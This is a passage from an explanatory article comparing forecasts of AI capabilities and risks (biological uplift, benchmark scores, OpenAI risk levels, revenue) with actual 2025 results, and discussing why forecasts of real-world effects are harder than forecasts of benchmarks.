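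The early arrival doesn't test whether 1.5% was right, and the outcome in 2028 will barely test it. A year without such an epidemic has a 98.5% chance if the risk is 1.5% and a 99.7% chance if it is 0.3%, so it would only slightly favour the lower estimate. Even a century at constant risk would bring an average of only 1.5 epidemics under the higher estimate and 0.3 under the lower. If companies and governments respond to the milestone by adopting safeguards, the 0.4% forecast may also become the relevant one.

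### Asking forecasters again

No one seems to have published new forecasts from the same 68 people since the institute reported that AI had reached the milestone. The closest thing is a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks. Half the novices had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025.

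The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters in the first study had expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a test, while those in the second expected AI to help novices much more than it did. If participants in the first study gave 1.5% because they thought a model that passed the test would also be useful in a laboratory, the trial is a reason to doubt that number, though a limited one, since newer models may help more and the trial involved only novices.

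Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The survey also asked forecasters what they would think after a future trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. Repeating the trial could therefore test whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would, much sooner than the conditional trees study can. Forecasters gave closer estimates in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so they may have converged because of the new evidence or because they didn't want to stand out.

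### Which milestones AI has reached

Other studies from 2025 also set milestones that people can now check. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened. Four questions were about risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models.

| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team on a virology test | After 2030, according to most participants | Reached by April 2025 |
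| AI scores 1.4 on RE-Bench by 2027 (METR) | Likely, according to many participants | Best score in Epoch AI's review of 2025: 1.13 |
| AI beats researchers on month-long, open-ended projects by 2027 (METR) | | No public result shows this yet |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises from low to medium in 2025 | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI's autonomy risk level rises from low to medium in 2025 | 65% | Yes |
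| OpenAI's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high in 2025 | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk level rises from medium to high in 2025 | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| AI progress is rapid by the end of 2030 (Karger and colleagues) | 14%, according to economists | Not yet due |

The RE-Bench score of 1.13 probably understates what AI could do at the time, because it covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. A milestone that depends on a company's policy can also disappear, as the persuasion question shows. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, any forecast conditional on that risk level would have become impossible to score.

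### Why accuracy about capabilities says little about effects

The 421 forecasters did well on benchmarks and less well on what AI would do outside them.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
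| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was several months old. But many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, and even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have reached only $19.2 billion. They underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public concern about AI, so readers can't apply a single correction to their other forecasts.

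These people were mostly junior, and half of them expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Other groups have had different problems. Superforecasters did worse than experts at forecasting AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. In the laboratory trial, their forecasts were closer to the result than the virologists' (their median for the AI group was 16%, and the virologists' was 40%), but the samples were too small to be sure of the ranking. AI researchers' forecasts of distant milestones have been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart.

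Benchmarks are easier to forecast partly because forecasters can extrapolate from earlier scores. Epoch AI suggests that a lack of comparable data made real-world effects harder to predict. Effects that would follow only from much more capable AI have no earlier cases, so forecasters have to rely on theory and analogies, which benchmark questions don't test.

Forecasters who are right about the near future also don't seem to lean towards any one view of the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the laboratory study, the 15 people who best predicted the trial had initially given a major outbreak a median chance of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small given how widely forecasters disagreed, with the middle half of the whole group ranging from 0.005% to 1%.
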